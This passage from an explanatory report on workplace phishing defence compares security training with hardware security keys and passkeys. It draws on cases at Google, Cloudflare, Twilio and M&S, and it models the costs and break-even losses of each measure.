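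None of these trials counted real break-ins or stolen money, which would have been difficult because successful attacks on any one employer are too rare to compare between groups. Employers also let their fake emails through their filters, so the click rates measure how people respond to messages that arrive but don't measure how many real phishing emails would arrive. The nearest evidence on actual harm is a study of 7,089 Korean organisations, cited by Ho and colleagues, in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer security incidents. But an organisation that does more training probably also spends more on filters and security staff, so we can't tell from the correlation which of them prevented the incidents.

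## How do hardware security keys stop phishing, and what happened where they were required?

Training tries to reduce the number of people who type a password into a fake site. A hardware security key makes a stolen password useless on its own, so that number matters much less. In *Security Keys* (2016), Lang, Czeskis and colleagues describe a design that Google built into its browser and login system, and that the FIDO Alliance, an industry body, made a standard. Because attackers can copy a login page and choose a lookalike address, the team assumed "that most users will fall for this trick."

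### How a site recognises a key

A hardware security key usually plugs into a USB port, and its chip can create pairs of cryptographic keys. Only the private key in each pair can produce signatures, which anyone can check with the public key.

A user registers the device once with each site. The browser gives the device the site's address, and the device creates a new public and private key pair for that address alone. The site stores the public key with the user's account, along with a handle that the device will need to retrieve the private key. In Google's version, the handle is the private key, encrypted together with the site's address so that only that device can decrypt it. A cheap device with little memory can therefore work with any number of sites.

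Each later login has five steps.

1. The user types a password, and the site sends the browser the handle and a challenge, which is a fresh random number.
2. The browser adds the address of the site it is connected to and passes everything to the device.
3. The device checks whether the handle belongs to that address. If it doesn't, the device returns an error and signs nothing.
4. If the address matches, the user touches the device, which then signs the address and the challenge.
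5. The site checks the signature with the public key it stored at registration.

In symbols, the device returns

signature = Sign(private key; address, challenge, counter).

The site checks that the signature matches its own address and the challenge it has just sent, so it rejects signatures made for another address and old signatures that someone recorded. The counter rises with every use, so if a site receives a lower count than before, someone has probably copied the device. The touch shows that a person is present, which makes it harder for malicious software to collect signatures unnoticed.

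The browser supplies the address to the key, so the user doesn't have to read it. The key compares addresses exactly, so even the last trick on Herley's list, putting PayPal's complete address in front of another domain, doesn't work.

### The same mistake, with a code and with a key

Suppose a payroll clerk gets a text message saying her password has expired. She believes it, opens the link, and trusts everything that follows.

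If the clerk's employer uses one-time codes, the fake page relays her password and then her code to the real site, as in the Canadian campaigns, and the attacker is logged in as her. The code is the same six digits wherever she types it, so the real site can't detect that it came through the fake page.

An employee who must use a hardware key can be tricked into entering her password on a fake login page as easily as anyone else. When the attacker's server submits the password to the real site, the site returns a challenge and her key's handle, which the server forwards to the fake page. The page prompts her to touch her key, but her browser also gives the key the fake page's address. Because the handle belongs to a different address, the key signs nothing. However many times she tries, the attacker gets only her password, which is not enough to log in without the key's signature.

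The attacker could have the fake page ask the clerk to register her key again, and the key would create a new key pair for the fake address. The real site would reject a signature from that pair because it has never stored the public key. Phoning her to ask for the code wouldn't work, because there is no code to read out. The attacker's remaining options avoid the login, for example by persuading her to install software.

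The key protected the clerk without her having to notice anything, and it would have protected any colleagues the message fooled. But the employer has to require the key at every login. If the site accepts a text-message code from people who have left their keys at home, the attacker can use the fake page to collect that code instead.

### Google's employees

The best-known evidence comes from Google, which began requiring keys for all its staff in early 2017. In July 2018, when Google had more than 85,000 employees, the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2018) quoted a company spokesperson as saying, "We have had no reported or confirmed account takeovers since implementing security keys."

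If 0.37% of Google's staff had fallen for phishing each year, the rate Herley used for American consumers, there would have been about 470 victims in those 18 months. Google reported none, but the consumer rate is a poor guide to what would have happened there without keys, since its staff had previously used one-time codes and were probably more careful than average. Google also didn't say how many takeovers it had before 2017, and it had no control group. Its count of "reported or confirmed" takeovers would also miss any that nobody discovered. As Lang and colleagues acknowledge, the security benefit is hard to measure because it consists of things that did not happen.

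Researchers had more success measuring how keys affected users and support staff. When Google moved more than 50,000 employees from one-time codes to keys, 3% of logins with codes failed during the period studied, while none failed with keys. At one login per working day, that is six or seven failures a year for each person using codes.

Logging in also became much faster. Most employees had a tiny security key that stayed in the USB port, so they only had to touch it. Most had previously used a USB device that typed a code as a keyboard would, so they had to click in the right box first and submit the form afterwards. The security keys took 0.2 to 0.7 seconds to create the signature, depending on the model.

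Support requests rose slightly as Google handed out the keys, then fell. Throughout, codes led to more requests than keys did. The support department estimated that the change saved thousands of hours a year. For scale, 5,000 hours a year would be about six minutes per employee.

These measurements also have weaknesses. The employee login times come from a single two-day period and may overrepresent people who log in often, and Google did not assign keys at random. All five researchers worked for the company promoting the design. But failed logins and help desk calls are much easier to count than prevented break-ins, and both favour keys.

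### How login checks performed against real attackers

Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, compared keys with other checks on ordinary Google accounts. Google asks for extra proof of identity when a login looks suspicious. They identified attempted hijackings from early 2018 and counted how many failed at each kind of check. Their data covered 300,000 checks on bots that try leaked or guessed passwords in bulk, 50,867 on phishers, and 453 on attackers targeting a particular person.

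| Check | Bots stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the last login location | 100% | 10% | Too few cases |
| Giving the phone number on file | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Code sent to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | Too few cases |
| Code from a phone app | 100% | 94% | Too few cases |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Tapping "yes" on a phone prompt | 100% | 99% | 90% |
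| Hardware security key | 100% | 100% | 2 of 2 |

Asking users questions about themselves stopped bots but did little against phishers, who can ask the same questions on their fake page. Phone prompts did better than codes sent by text message, perhaps because a prompt can show the location and device type of the person logging in, while a text message shows only the code.

The perfect scores for keys come from very few attempts. The margin of error on the phishing figure is 28 percentage points, which suggests a sample of about a dozen. If all 12 of 12 phishing attempts failed, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as 22%. This study therefore can't show that keys stop more phishing than text messages do. The argument that they do depends on how keys work, which gives a specific reason for a relayed login to fail.

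The 96% score for text messages is probably too high for organisations today. It comes from 2018, when many attackers didn't try to obtain the code. Phishers who met this check skipped it 38% of the time to look for another one. Since then, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security has documented more than 100 campaigns that relay codes automatically.

### One kind of attack at two companies

In the summer of 2022, attackers sent text messages to employees of many technology companies, directing them to copies of their employers' login pages. Twilio, whose software lets businesses send texts and make calls, and Cloudflare, which protects websites and speeds them up, published accounts of very similar attacks on their employees.

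According to Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022), in mid-July current and former employees received hundreds of messages that appeared to come from the IT department, with notices such as an expired password or a changed schedule. Some employees entered their login details, which the attackers used to reach internal tools and customer data. Twilio learned of the intrusion on 4 August and last saw the attackers active on 9 August.

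The attack affected 209 of Twilio's more than 270,000 customers. The attackers also added their own devices to the accounts of 93 users of Authy, a Twilio app that produces one-time codes. An added device can produce the same codes as the owner's phone, so a phishing attack on one company could weaken the login checks of others.

Cloudflare received its phishing messages on 20 July (Cloudflare, 2022). At least 76 employees got one in less than a minute, and some of their relatives did too. The messages linked to a domain that joined the names of Cloudflare and Okta, its login provider, with a hyphen. The attackers had registered it less than 40 minutes earlier, so Cloudflare's monitoring for lookalike domains hadn't yet detected it.

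Cloudflare's staff responded about as well as anyone could hope. Employees started reporting the messages within a minute or so. The security team had blocked the site on company devices by 22:52, three minutes after the attack began, and warned all staff six minutes later. Three people still typed in their passwords. Cloudflare finished resetting those passwords at 23:37, about 48 minutes after the first message went out. If the company had relied on codes from a phone app, which typically change every 30 to 60 seconds, the attackers could have used them to get in long before the reset.

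Cloudflare's logs recorded the attackers entering correct passwords at the real login page and then failing the security key check. This is better evidence than Google's clean record because it shows specific attacks that the keys stopped after every earlier defence had failed.

Three of the 76 recipients, or 3.9%, fell for the messages. The lessons in San Diego cut clicks by an eighth. If training had cut the 3.9% rate by the same proportion, the chance of at least one victim would have fallen only from 95% to 93%, assuming recipients fall for such messages independently.

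This comparison covers only two companies and wasn't a controlled experiment. Twilio doesn't say which second login check its employees had been using, though it reports that independent researchers found the wider campaign was collecting one-time codes as well as passwords. Cloudflare also had a commercial reason to publicize its account, since it sells several of the products it credits. But Twilio's response supports the same explanation. It first ordered more compulsory training, and by the end of its investigation it had also given every employee a device that meets the FIDO standard.

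After the login steps, the fake page would have offered a download containing remote-control software, which a security key couldn't have stopped. No Cloudflare employee got that far, and the company says its other defences would have blocked the installation. It didn't reprimand the three employees who typed in their passwords, because it wants people to report mistakes rather than hide them.

### Seasonal workers and laboratories

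Keys could be easier to introduce at a technology company than elsewhere. *Phishing-Resistant Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA) Success Story*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes the experience of the US Department of Agriculture. The department has more than 130,000 employees, some of whom work in places where ordinary office security is awkward.

Federal employees normally log in with a smart card, which also resists phishing. But the department's seasonal workers weren't eligible for one, and eligible employees could wait months for theirs. In laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, a card wouldn't survive the decontamination required to take it out of the building. The department had been giving people without cards a waiver to log in with just a username and password, which left their accounts vulnerable to phishing.

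The department closed much of that gap by having some employees use a login credential stored in a chip in their Windows computer and by testing hardware keys that could survive decontamination. About 40,000 people have registered. Users of more than 600 internal applications already went through one central login, so the department could protect all of those applications by changing only that login. It also linked the credentials to its personnel records to issue and withdraw them automatically as people joined and left.

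The report doesn't count phishing incidents before or after the change, so it can't show how much harm the department avoided. But it shows that a large organisation with seasonal staff and unusual workplaces can introduce this kind of login. An employer whose applications each have a separate login page would face much more work.

### What keys cost their users

Keys cost money and sometimes lock people out. Lang and colleagues found models for as little as $6, and KrebsOnSecurity reported that a basic one cost $20 in 2018. Google bought about two per employee, one for each computer. If they last five years, two $20 keys cost $8 per employee per year.

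Based on the earlier estimate of 5.8 minutes and Herley's value for an hour, an average American consumer can expect to lose about $1.40 a year to phishing. Buying two keys therefore fails his test for that consumer, even if the keys stop all phishing. But a firm of 1,000 people would spend $8,000 a year, at $8 a person, and break even if the keys prevented one average case of business email compromise, at $123,000, every 15 years. Setting up the system and replacing lost keys would add to the firm's costs.

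People also need to have the key with them. Doerfler and colleagues found that, among Google users who had turned on two-factor login, those asked for a key passed the check 67% of the time, compared with 82% of the time for those asked for a text-message code. Almost everyone who tried to use a key succeeded, so the failures came from people who gave up or chose another method, many presumably because they didn't have the key with them.

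In a Google experiment with a broader group of users, 38% didn't have access to their phone when asked for it (Google, 2019). Google says it doesn't require an extra check at every login because of this kind of friction and the risk of locking people out. About 98% of the two-factor users who failed a check got into their accounts within a week, but a lockout of even a few days could keep someone from working.

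*Don't punish all of us*, by Dutson, Allen and colleagues, reports a survey of 4,275 students and staff at Brigham Young University about their first year with Duo, a compulsory two-factor system. About 47% had been unable to get into their account at least once because of it, and 86% found it annoying. Half would have preferred the university not to use it, even though most said it was easy to use and made them feel more secure. Staff liked it much better than students did. The survey covered phone prompts and typed codes as well as keys, so it doesn't measure the burden of keys alone. Some of the reported causes, such as a flat battery or no phone signal, wouldn't affect a key, but someone who left their key at home could still be locked out.

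People have found security keys harder to set up than to use. Dutson and colleagues describe two studies in which many people struggled to register a YubiKey, a common brand. A group who used one day to day found it easy and mostly preferred it to other methods. Better instructions helped in another study, where a third more people completed the set-up after the researchers' recommendations were partly adopted. Golla, Ho and colleagues, in *Driving 2FA Adoption at Scale*, summarise further research in which people worried about losing the device and didn't see what it offered beyond a strong password.

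An analysis of login records at two American universities estimated that the average user spends tens of minutes a year on two-factor login. That is far less than Sasse's example of 30 minutes a day spent logging in, but several times the 5.8 minutes that the average consumer loses to phishing. A second check that takes extra time can therefore fail Herley's test for consumers but still be worthwhile for an employer.

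### Passkeys

A passkey removes most of the expense by putting the same kind of site-bound credential on a phone or computer the user already owns. The user unlocks it with a fingerprint, a face scan or the device's PIN, and the device signs the site's challenge. The fingerprint never goes to the site. Many passkeys sync between the user's devices through a cloud account, so a user who loses a phone may not lose every login.

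Synced passkeys can't reach the highest of NIST's assurance levels because someone could export them from the cloud, according to Biometric Update's *Passkeys now pervasive but passwords persist in enterprise authentication*. A passkey that stays on one piece of hardware can reach that level, so an employer may accept synced passkeys for most staff but give hardware keys to its system administrators.

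The FIDO Alliance estimated that people were using more than five billion passkeys in May 2026. By October its estimate had risen to seven billion, according to Eurasia Review's *The World Is Going Passwordless*. One person can have dozens, so these totals are a poor measure of how often people use them. The Alliance's yearly index, based on figures from large consumer services, is more informative. The 2025 results below come from Shrivastava's *Passkeys see uptake, but slow adoption keeps passwords in use for now*, and the 2026 results, which cover 15 services, come from Biometric Update's *Passkeys move from availability to everyday use, FIDO Index finds*.

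| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that could use a passkey | 93% | 90% |
| Accounts with one enrolled | 36% | 38% |
| Successful logins that used one | 26% | 36% |
| Login attempts that succeed with a passkey | 93% | 93% |
| Login attempts that succeed by other methods | 63% | 78% |
| Average time saved per login | 23 seconds | 27 seconds |

Enrolment hardly changed, so most of the growth seems to have come from people using passkeys they already had. The large rise in success by other methods more likely came from a change in which services supplied data, or how they counted, than from people suddenly remembering their passwords better.

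Someone who logs in with a passkey once a week and saves 27 seconds each time gains about 23 minutes a year. If a passkey saves time, it passes Herley's test even for a user no phisher will ever target. The real saving could be smaller, because a passkey takes some time to set up and people who chose to enrol may be quicker with any login method. But no plausible correction would make a passkey take as much time as checking web addresses for a minute a day.

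All eight services in the 2026 index that measured phishing reported fewer successful attacks after introducing passkeys, and three reported fewer account takeovers. The index doesn't give the size of the reductions in a comparable form. An organisation that promotes passkeys collected the figures from companies that had adopted them.

Other data show slower adoption. Dashlane, which makes a password manager, examined its customers' logins from July 2025 to June 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* reports that passkeys accounted for 28% of those logins at Google, 17% at Amazon and 8% at eBay. Dashlane already fills in its customers' passwords, so they have less to gain from switching to passkeys than most people.

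FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) describes a survey of 1,400 managers at organisations with at least 500 employees. Just over two-thirds said their organisations were introducing passkeys for staff or testing them. Biometric Update reports that among those that had begun, more than a third saw fewer requests for password resets and 32% saw fewer phishing incidents. The drop in phishing is modest, given that passkeys leave nothing on a fake login page for an attacker to reuse. A likely reason is that most of these organisations still use passwords alongside passkeys.

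Google required its employees to use security keys, and Cloudflare required them for every application. Few consumer services have gone that far, although Yahoo Japan's owner has announced that its users must switch to passkeys by spring 2027. If a service still accepts a password and a typed code, attackers can use a fake page to request those from a passkey user instead.

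## Which attacks remain once passwords can no longer be phished?

When a company requires a hardware security key or a passkey at every login, a fake login page collects nothing an attacker can use. Attackers can still get in wherever the company grants access without asking for either, and some can steal money without getting in.

Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) claims that a second login check can block over 99% of attacks on accounts. More than 97% of those attacks are attempts to guess passwords in bulk, according to a summary of Microsoft's data by the security company SOCRadar. Techniques that can get around a second check, such as relaying a login or stealing a session, make up less than 3%. A login check that stopped only password guessing would therefore still block over 97% of attacks. The 99% figure also counts attempts rather than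 damage, although one successful attack does more harm than many failed guesses.

### Getting in without the key

The simplest way around a security key is a weaker login method that the company has left enabled. Disabling that method closes this route, and giving each employee a spare key prevents most of the resulting lockouts. Someone must still decide what to do when an employee has urgent work but neither key. A temporary exemption reopens the route, so it should at least expire automatically.

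Attackers can also steal the session cookie after a login, which shows that the user has already logged in. Malicious software on an employee's computer can copy this cookie even when the employee logged in with a genuine key. Device-bound sessions make the copy much less useful without requiring anything extra from the employee. The site issues cookies that soon expire, and the browser can renew them only by signing a challenge with a private key held in that computer's hardware. An attacker who has moved a cookie to another machine can't renew it. Malicious software can still use the session from the employee's own computer, so IT staff have to judge whether a suspicious alert justifies cutting off an employee's access.

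Employees can even let an attacker in through the real login page. An attacker's app with a harmless name may ask for permission to read their mail. In device code phishing, an employee types a short code into the real site, which approves a login on the attacker's device. The key works normally in both cases because the address is correct. In early 2026, Microsoft described device code phishing as an emerging technique, not yet on the scale of the main phishing methods.

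An employer can block most of these approvals by turning off code-based login for people who don't need it and letting staff connect only the apps an administrator has accepted. The administrator still has to judge each app but can take a day to do it, while an employee sees the request in the middle of other work.

An application that a company was right to approve can still expose its data. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens from Drift, a sales-chat application, and used them to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies that had connected the two. Security keys at those companies couldn't have prevented this, because the application used its tokens without anyone logging in. Narrower permissions would have limited what the attackers could copy. Other software has the same weakness. According to the Greek trade magazine InfoCom (2026), Microsoft's incident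 responders repeatedly see attackers break into a person's account, find the stored credentials that programs use, and continue the attack with those credentials.

### Persuading the help desk

People lose security keys and break phones, so every employer needs a way to register a new login device without the old one. An attacker who gets through that procedure can register their own device and log in as the employee, even if the employer requires security keys.

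The US health department has described one such attack on a health system, according to the email-security company Paubox. The attacker telephoned the help desk from a local number, posing as an employee who handled payments. The caller gave a corporate ID and the last four digits of the employee's Social Security number, said their phone was broken, and persuaded the help desk to enrol a new device. The attacker then changed bank details to divert payments meant for the health system.

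The caller had passed the identity check. Telling help-desk staff to be more suspicious might have helped a little, but the procedure accepted facts that a thief can buy or steal. The department recommends calling the employee back. If the employee's phone is broken, the help desk can ask their manager to confirm the request, or require a visit. Cisco's security research group, Talos, also recommends controls on the enrolment of new devices. Someone must still handle requests from employees who are abroad while their manager is on holiday, and an attacker will probably claim to be in that situation.

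Marks and Spencer, the British retailer, suffered a much larger loss after an impersonation in April 2025, which its chairman, Archie Norman, described to MPs that July (House of Commons, *Oral evidence*, 2025). The attackers got in on 17 April by posing as a particular person and supplying that person's details. Their entry also partly involved another company. M&S discovered them two days later and shut down many of its own systems to contain the damage, which stopped online sales for weeks. It estimated the lost profit at £300 million before insurance.

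Norman told MPs that the attackers "didn't just rock up and say 'Would you change my password?'" He didn't say whom they had deceived. He listed two-factor login among the company's precautions but didn't say which kind, so his evidence doesn't show whether security keys would have made a difference. If the attackers persuaded someone to reset an account, keys alone would not have stopped them.

He also stressed that about 50,000 people worked on the company's systems and that an attacker needed to fool only one. Connections between old and new systems made it harder to confine an intruder. So although the attackers got in through impersonation, that explains only part of why the attack cost so much.

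A rough calculation shows how much identity checking such a loss could justify. Suppose a company with 50,000 users handles two resets per user each year, and a proper check takes an extra ten minutes each for the caller and the help desk. That is about 33,000 hours a year, or £670,000 at £20 an hour. The check would break even if it prevented one £300 million loss every 450 years. But M&S is an extreme case. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* gives IBM's average cost for attacks using social engineering, such as posing as help-desk staff, as $5.23 million, or about £4 million. At that average, the check would need to prevent one attack every six years, which is plausible for a company that size but far from certain.

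Attackers can still take over consumer accounts through account recovery. If a site will replace a lost passkey after sending a code to an old email address, anyone who gets into that email can take the account. A second registered device, or a waiting period during which the site warns the owner, makes this harder without relying on anyone to spot a fake. But when someone has lost every device, the site must either judge whether the person asking is the owner or refuse, which may lock the owner out permanently.

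### When the user runs the attacker's software

Some attackers persuade the user to run malicious software instead of attacking the account. In a method called ClickFix, a web page shows a fake error or security check and tells the visitor to run a command to get past it. Others call the user, claim to be from the IT department, and ask for remote access to the computer.

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, found that 36% of the incidents it handled between May 2024 and May 2025 began with social engineering. More than a third of those began with methods other than phishing, such as planted search results, fake system prompts or manipulation of a help desk. So at least 12% of its cases started in ways that a lesson about phishing links might not cover.

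An employer can allow only approved programs to run, stop most employees from installing others, and block calls from outside accounts on its workplace chat system. A payroll clerk may hardly notice these limits, but software developers would notice them constantly because they run unfamiliar code every day. Someone therefore has to decide how much freedom each job needs and when to approve an exception.

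### Payment fraud without a break-in

On 1 June 2026, one attacker sent emails to more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organisations in less than three hours. Microsoft (2026) describes two kinds of message in its review of email threats from April to June. In one, the attacker posed as a sales executive and asked for a list of unpaid invoices with customers' contact details. In the other, the attacker posed as the chief executive and asked for their salary to be paid into a new bank account.

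Neither message had a link or an attachment, so knowing how to read a web address would not have helped the recipient. A security key would not have helped either, because a recipient who replied and did as asked would have sent the money or the customer list without giving away a password. Most attempts at this kind of fraud start with a message that reveals even less. About 90% of the opening messages that Microsoft counted in the quarter were generic, such as asking whether the recipient was at their desk.

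The usual control is a call-back. Before changing bank details, an employee telephones the supplier or colleague on a number already in the company's records, and a second employee approves the change. This works even if an attacker has taken over the supplier's real mailbox and sent the request from it. It also helps against voice cloning, because the employee makes the call instead of trusting a familiar voice on an incoming one.

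A ten-minute call to confirm a supplier's new bank details costs $5 if staff time is worth $30 an hour. The average reported loss from business email compromise is about $123,000, so the calls break even if they stop one fraud in about 25,000 changes of bank details. But anyone who gives second approval has to look at the request rather than just press a button, and someone has to decide what to do when the supplier doesn't answer and the invoice is due that day.

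### Have attackers changed route?

Critics of technical controls argue that attackers who find one route closed will take another. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* report figures from Microsoft's incident responders on how intruders first got in.

| First way in | July 2024 to June 2025 | July 2025 to June 2026 |
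|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 7% | 23% |
| Other social engineering | 15% | 7% |
| Flaws in software exposed to the internet | 15% | 24% |

The first row rose and the second fell, the opposite of what we would expect if keys were pushing attackers from phishing to other kinds of deception. But the percentages combine victims that required keys with victims that didn't, so they are a weak test. Microsoft may also have changed its categories. Its 2025 report attributed 28% of breaches to phishing or social engineering, while the first two rows for that year add up to 22%.

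Verizon's data don't show a clear shift either. TechTarget notes that phishing stayed at 16% of breaches, and pretexting, in which the attacker usually deals with the victim live, stayed at 6%. Credential abuse fell to 13%, but according to Security Point Break (2026), part of that drop came from Verizon starting to list pretexting separately. Both companies did find more break-ins through software flaws, which rose from 20% to 31% in Verizon's data. Attackers may be choosing that route because it has become easier, regardless of any change in passwords.

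Microsoft's disruption of Tycoon2FA in March 2026 provides a better test of displacement than these shares. Criminals used the service to run phishing campaigns, and messages linked to it fell from an average of 15.1 million a month in late 2025 to 1.2 million in June. If its customers had moved to rival services, the rivals' message volumes should have risen.

Tycoon2FA had been a leading source of phishing pages hidden behind a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps out automated visitors, including security scanners. Its share of these attacks fell from 41% of nearly 12 million in March to 12% of 2.2 million in June. Attacks that didn't use Tycoon2FA also fell, from roughly 7 million to 2 million, and Microsoft found no replacement of comparable size.

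The relief was partly temporary. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026), which covers the following quarter, reports that CAPTCHA-protected phishing had recovered and that email phishing as a whole rose sharply towards the end of September. Malicious phone calls had already been increasing. By the end of June, attackers were attempting nearly ten times as many calls a week on Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat and calling service, as in mid-2025, though a growing share went unanswered or ended quickly.

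Attackers adapt, though it can take months. Disrupting a criminal service differs from requiring security keys because the service can rebuild, while a stolen password remains useless at a site that requires a key.

### When displacement still leaves a gain

An attack pays when

s × G > c,

where s is the chance of success against one target, G is what the attacker gains from a success, and c is what it costs to try. Suppose an attacker can send a million phishing messages for $1,000, or a tenth of a cent each, and one in 100 recipients falls for it. The attacker makes money if each success brings in more than 10 cents. If the attacker instead pays someone $20 an hour to make six calls an hour, each attempt costs $3.33. With the same success rate, a victim must now be worth more than $333.

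These prices are invented, but they show why someone with a nearly worthless account is no longer worth attacking while a large retailer still is. In Expert Insights' *97% Of Identity Attacks Involve Passwords, Says Microsoft*, Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, similarly argues that a thief can still take one person's device but can't steal passkeys in bulk. He has an interest in promoting passkeys, but his reasoning follows from how they work. Unit 42's evidence in Palo Alto Networks' *Social Engineering on the Rise* is consistent with it. The attackers described there exploit help desks by researching particular people and dealing with them in real time, which takes more work than sending everyone the same email.

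Displacement would cancel the gain only if the new attacks did as much total harm as the old ones. Suppose keys stop 100 account takeovers a year, but ten of those attackers succeed through the help desk instead. The company is still better off unless those ten attacks do, on average, at least ten times as much damage as an ordinary takeover. That could happen at a company like M&S, where one intrusion can stop online sales. A large employer that buys keys but doesn't change its reset procedure may therefore gain much less than a small one.

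Payment fraud is the main exception to the claim that other routes scale badly. The June campaign reached 42,000 organisations without anyone researching each victim, and language models could also reduce the work of the follow-up conversations. Reported losses haven't risen sharply so far. Nacha's *FBI's IC3 Finds Almost $8.5 Billion Lost to Business Email Compromise* (2025) gives close to $2.8 billion for 2024, so the $3.05 billion for 2025 was an increase of about a tenth, well below the 26% rise in all reported internet crime. Only about $30 million of the 2025 losses involved a known use of AI, according to KnowBe4's *FBI: Americans Lost More Than $20 billion to Fraud Last Year* (2026), although victims often can't tell whether AI was used.

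### The losses left for training

Once an employer requires security keys everywhere, it no longer needs to train staff to protect their passwords from fake login pages. Training can't do much about software flaws or stolen application tokens. It can still help with losses from staff misusing powers they need for their jobs, such as resetting logins, changing suppliers' bank details, approving apps or installing software.

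Most of these powers belong to far fewer people than passwords do, and the lesson can be much more specific than "be careful with emails". An accounts clerk needs to know that the call-back rule applies even when the caller seems to be the chief executive in a hurry. The company also needs to support a clerk who delays a genuine payment by following the rule, or staff will learn that speed matters more.

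Consumers remain more exposed to scams that rely on persuasion. People who complained to the FBI in 2025 lost $2.1 billion to fake technical support alone. A victim may log in to the right bank with a passkey and then send the money themselves. The bank can delay or refuse an unusual payment, but if customers can override its warning, they still have to decide whether the caller is lying.

An employer can test the narrower kind of training by sending its accounts department fake requests to change bank details and counting how many lead to a call-back. The trials in San Diego and elsewhere measured how general staff responded to phishing emails, so the poor results don't show whether this training would work.

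## How should an employer divide its money between training and technical controls?

An employer pays for the time its employees spend on security training, and it can lose far more to one phishing attack than any of them could. The consumers in Herley's calculation spend their own time, and on average they lose only about $1.40 a year to phishing. Advice that wastes a consumer's time may therefore be worthwhile for a firm. Unlike a consumer, a firm can also change the login system for everybody at once.

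A security measure pays for itself when

r × L > C,

where L is what the firm expects to lose to phishing in a year, r is the share of those losses the measure prevents, and C is what the measure costs per year. Dividing C by r gives the break-even loss, the smallest expected loss at which the measure is worth buying. This is Herley's test again, with the firm's money in place of the user's minutes.

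### A worked example

A hypothetical firm has 10,000 staff whose time costs $40 an hour. The numbers here are illustrative, and a real firm should use its own.

An annual course that takes one hour costs the firm 10,000 × $40 = $400,000 a year in staff time. If it cuts phishing losses by 10%, it breaks even when the firm expects to lose

$400,000 ÷ 0.10 = $4 million a year.

The 10% figure is generous. In the San Diego trial, embedded lessons prevented between a twelfth and an eighth of clicks, but the annual course had no measurable effect.

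Now suppose the firm gives each employee two hardware security keys at $30 each. (A basic one cost $20 in 2018.) The keys cost $600,000, or $120,000 a year if they last five years. If each employee needs half an hour to enrol them, that adds $200,000, or $40,000 a year over the same period. The total is $160,000 a year before support. If the keys prevent 60% of phishing losses, they break even at

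$160,000 ÷ 0.60 = about $270,000 a year.

The 60% figure is a guess. Security keys stop fake login pages from capturing a usable login, but they don't stop malware or payment fraud, which can also start with an email.

The course breaks even if the firm would otherwise expect to lose $400 per employee a year, and the keys break even at $27. IBM puts the average cost of an attack using social engineering at $5.23 million. At that cost, the course breaks even if the firm would otherwise suffer about three such attacks every four years, and the keys if it would suffer one every 20 years.

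A firm considering both should also work out how much the second would save once it has the first. Once keys have removed 60% of the losses, training that prevents 10% of the rest saves only 4% of the original losses, and its break-even loss rises to $10 million. At a firm that expects to lose $5 million a year, the $400,000 course saves $500,000 by itself, but only $200,000 if the firm already has keys. Buying the course first makes much less difference to the keys, whose break-even loss rises only to about $300,000.

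A course might prevent more than 10% of the remaining losses if it concentrated on attacks that security keys don't stop. That possibility is a good reason to change what the course teaches, and perhaps who takes it.

### How far the assumptions can move

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Course breaks even at | Keys break even at |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $4.0 million | $0.27 million |
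| Staff time costs $60 an hour | $6.0 million | $0.30 million |
| Each measure works half as well | $8.0 million | $0.53 million |
| The course takes 20 minutes | $1.3 million | $0.27 million |
| The course supplier charges $100,000 a year | $5.0 million | $0.27 million |
| Keys cost $20 each | $4.0 million | $0.20 million |
| Lockouts cost $188,000 a year | $4.0 million | $0.58 million |
| Connecting keys to the firm's systems costs $1 million | $4.0 million | $0.60 million |

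The lockout figure assumes that 47% of the firm's staff, the share in the survey by Dutson and colleagues, get locked out once a year, and that each lockout takes an hour of somebody's time. The figure is probably too high for keys, since the survey also covered other methods. A firm that uses codes already pays for lockouts, and Google's support requests fell when it switched from codes to keys.

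If we combine the lockouts, the $1 million project and keys that work half as well, the break-even loss for keys is $1.8 million, less than half the course's. With the original costs, keys have a lower break-even loss than the course as long as they prevent more than 4% of phishing losses. The course can't pay for itself at a firm that expects to lose $270,000 a year to phishing, even if it prevents the whole loss, because it costs more than that.

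An hour of training may cost the firm less than $40, because employees can catch up on their work later. If the firm loses only half of each hour's output, the course breaks even at $2 million. But some employees will catch up in unpaid time, and others by hurrying through their email, which is when people tend to click on malicious links.

Keys can also be cheaper than in the example. A firm whose staff can use passkeys on the devices they already have might pay only for enrolment, which would lower the break-even loss to about $67,000. Brussels Signal's *UK cyber security centre recommends ditching passwords for passkeys* (2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told organisations that passkeys would speed up logins and reduce what they spend on text-message codes.

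### Fewer clicks and smaller losses

The example assumes that training cuts losses by the same proportion as it cuts clicks. Losses fall by much less when an attacker needs only one victim, which is often the case, according to an NCSC article quoted in *Phishing Defenses* on the Shostack + Friends Blog.

Suppose 10% of untrained staff click, training lowers that to 9%, and an attack succeeds if anyone clicks. The third column gives the expected loss at which the $400,000 course would break even.

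| People targeted in each attack | Successful attacks prevented | Course breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $4.0 million |
| 5 | 8.2% | $4.9 million |
| 20 | 3.4% | $12 million |
| 100 | Almost none | Practically never |

A case in the NCSC's *Phishing attacks*, a guide for medium and large organisations, shows how much defences other than training matter. Attackers sent 1,800 emails with a fake invoice to a financial company of about 4,000 people. The filter detected malicious software in 1,750 of them. Staff clicked on 14 of the 50 that got through, but 13 times the software failed to run because the computer was up to date. The one time it installed itself, the company detected and blocked its attempted connection to its operator, and cleaned the computer within a few hours.

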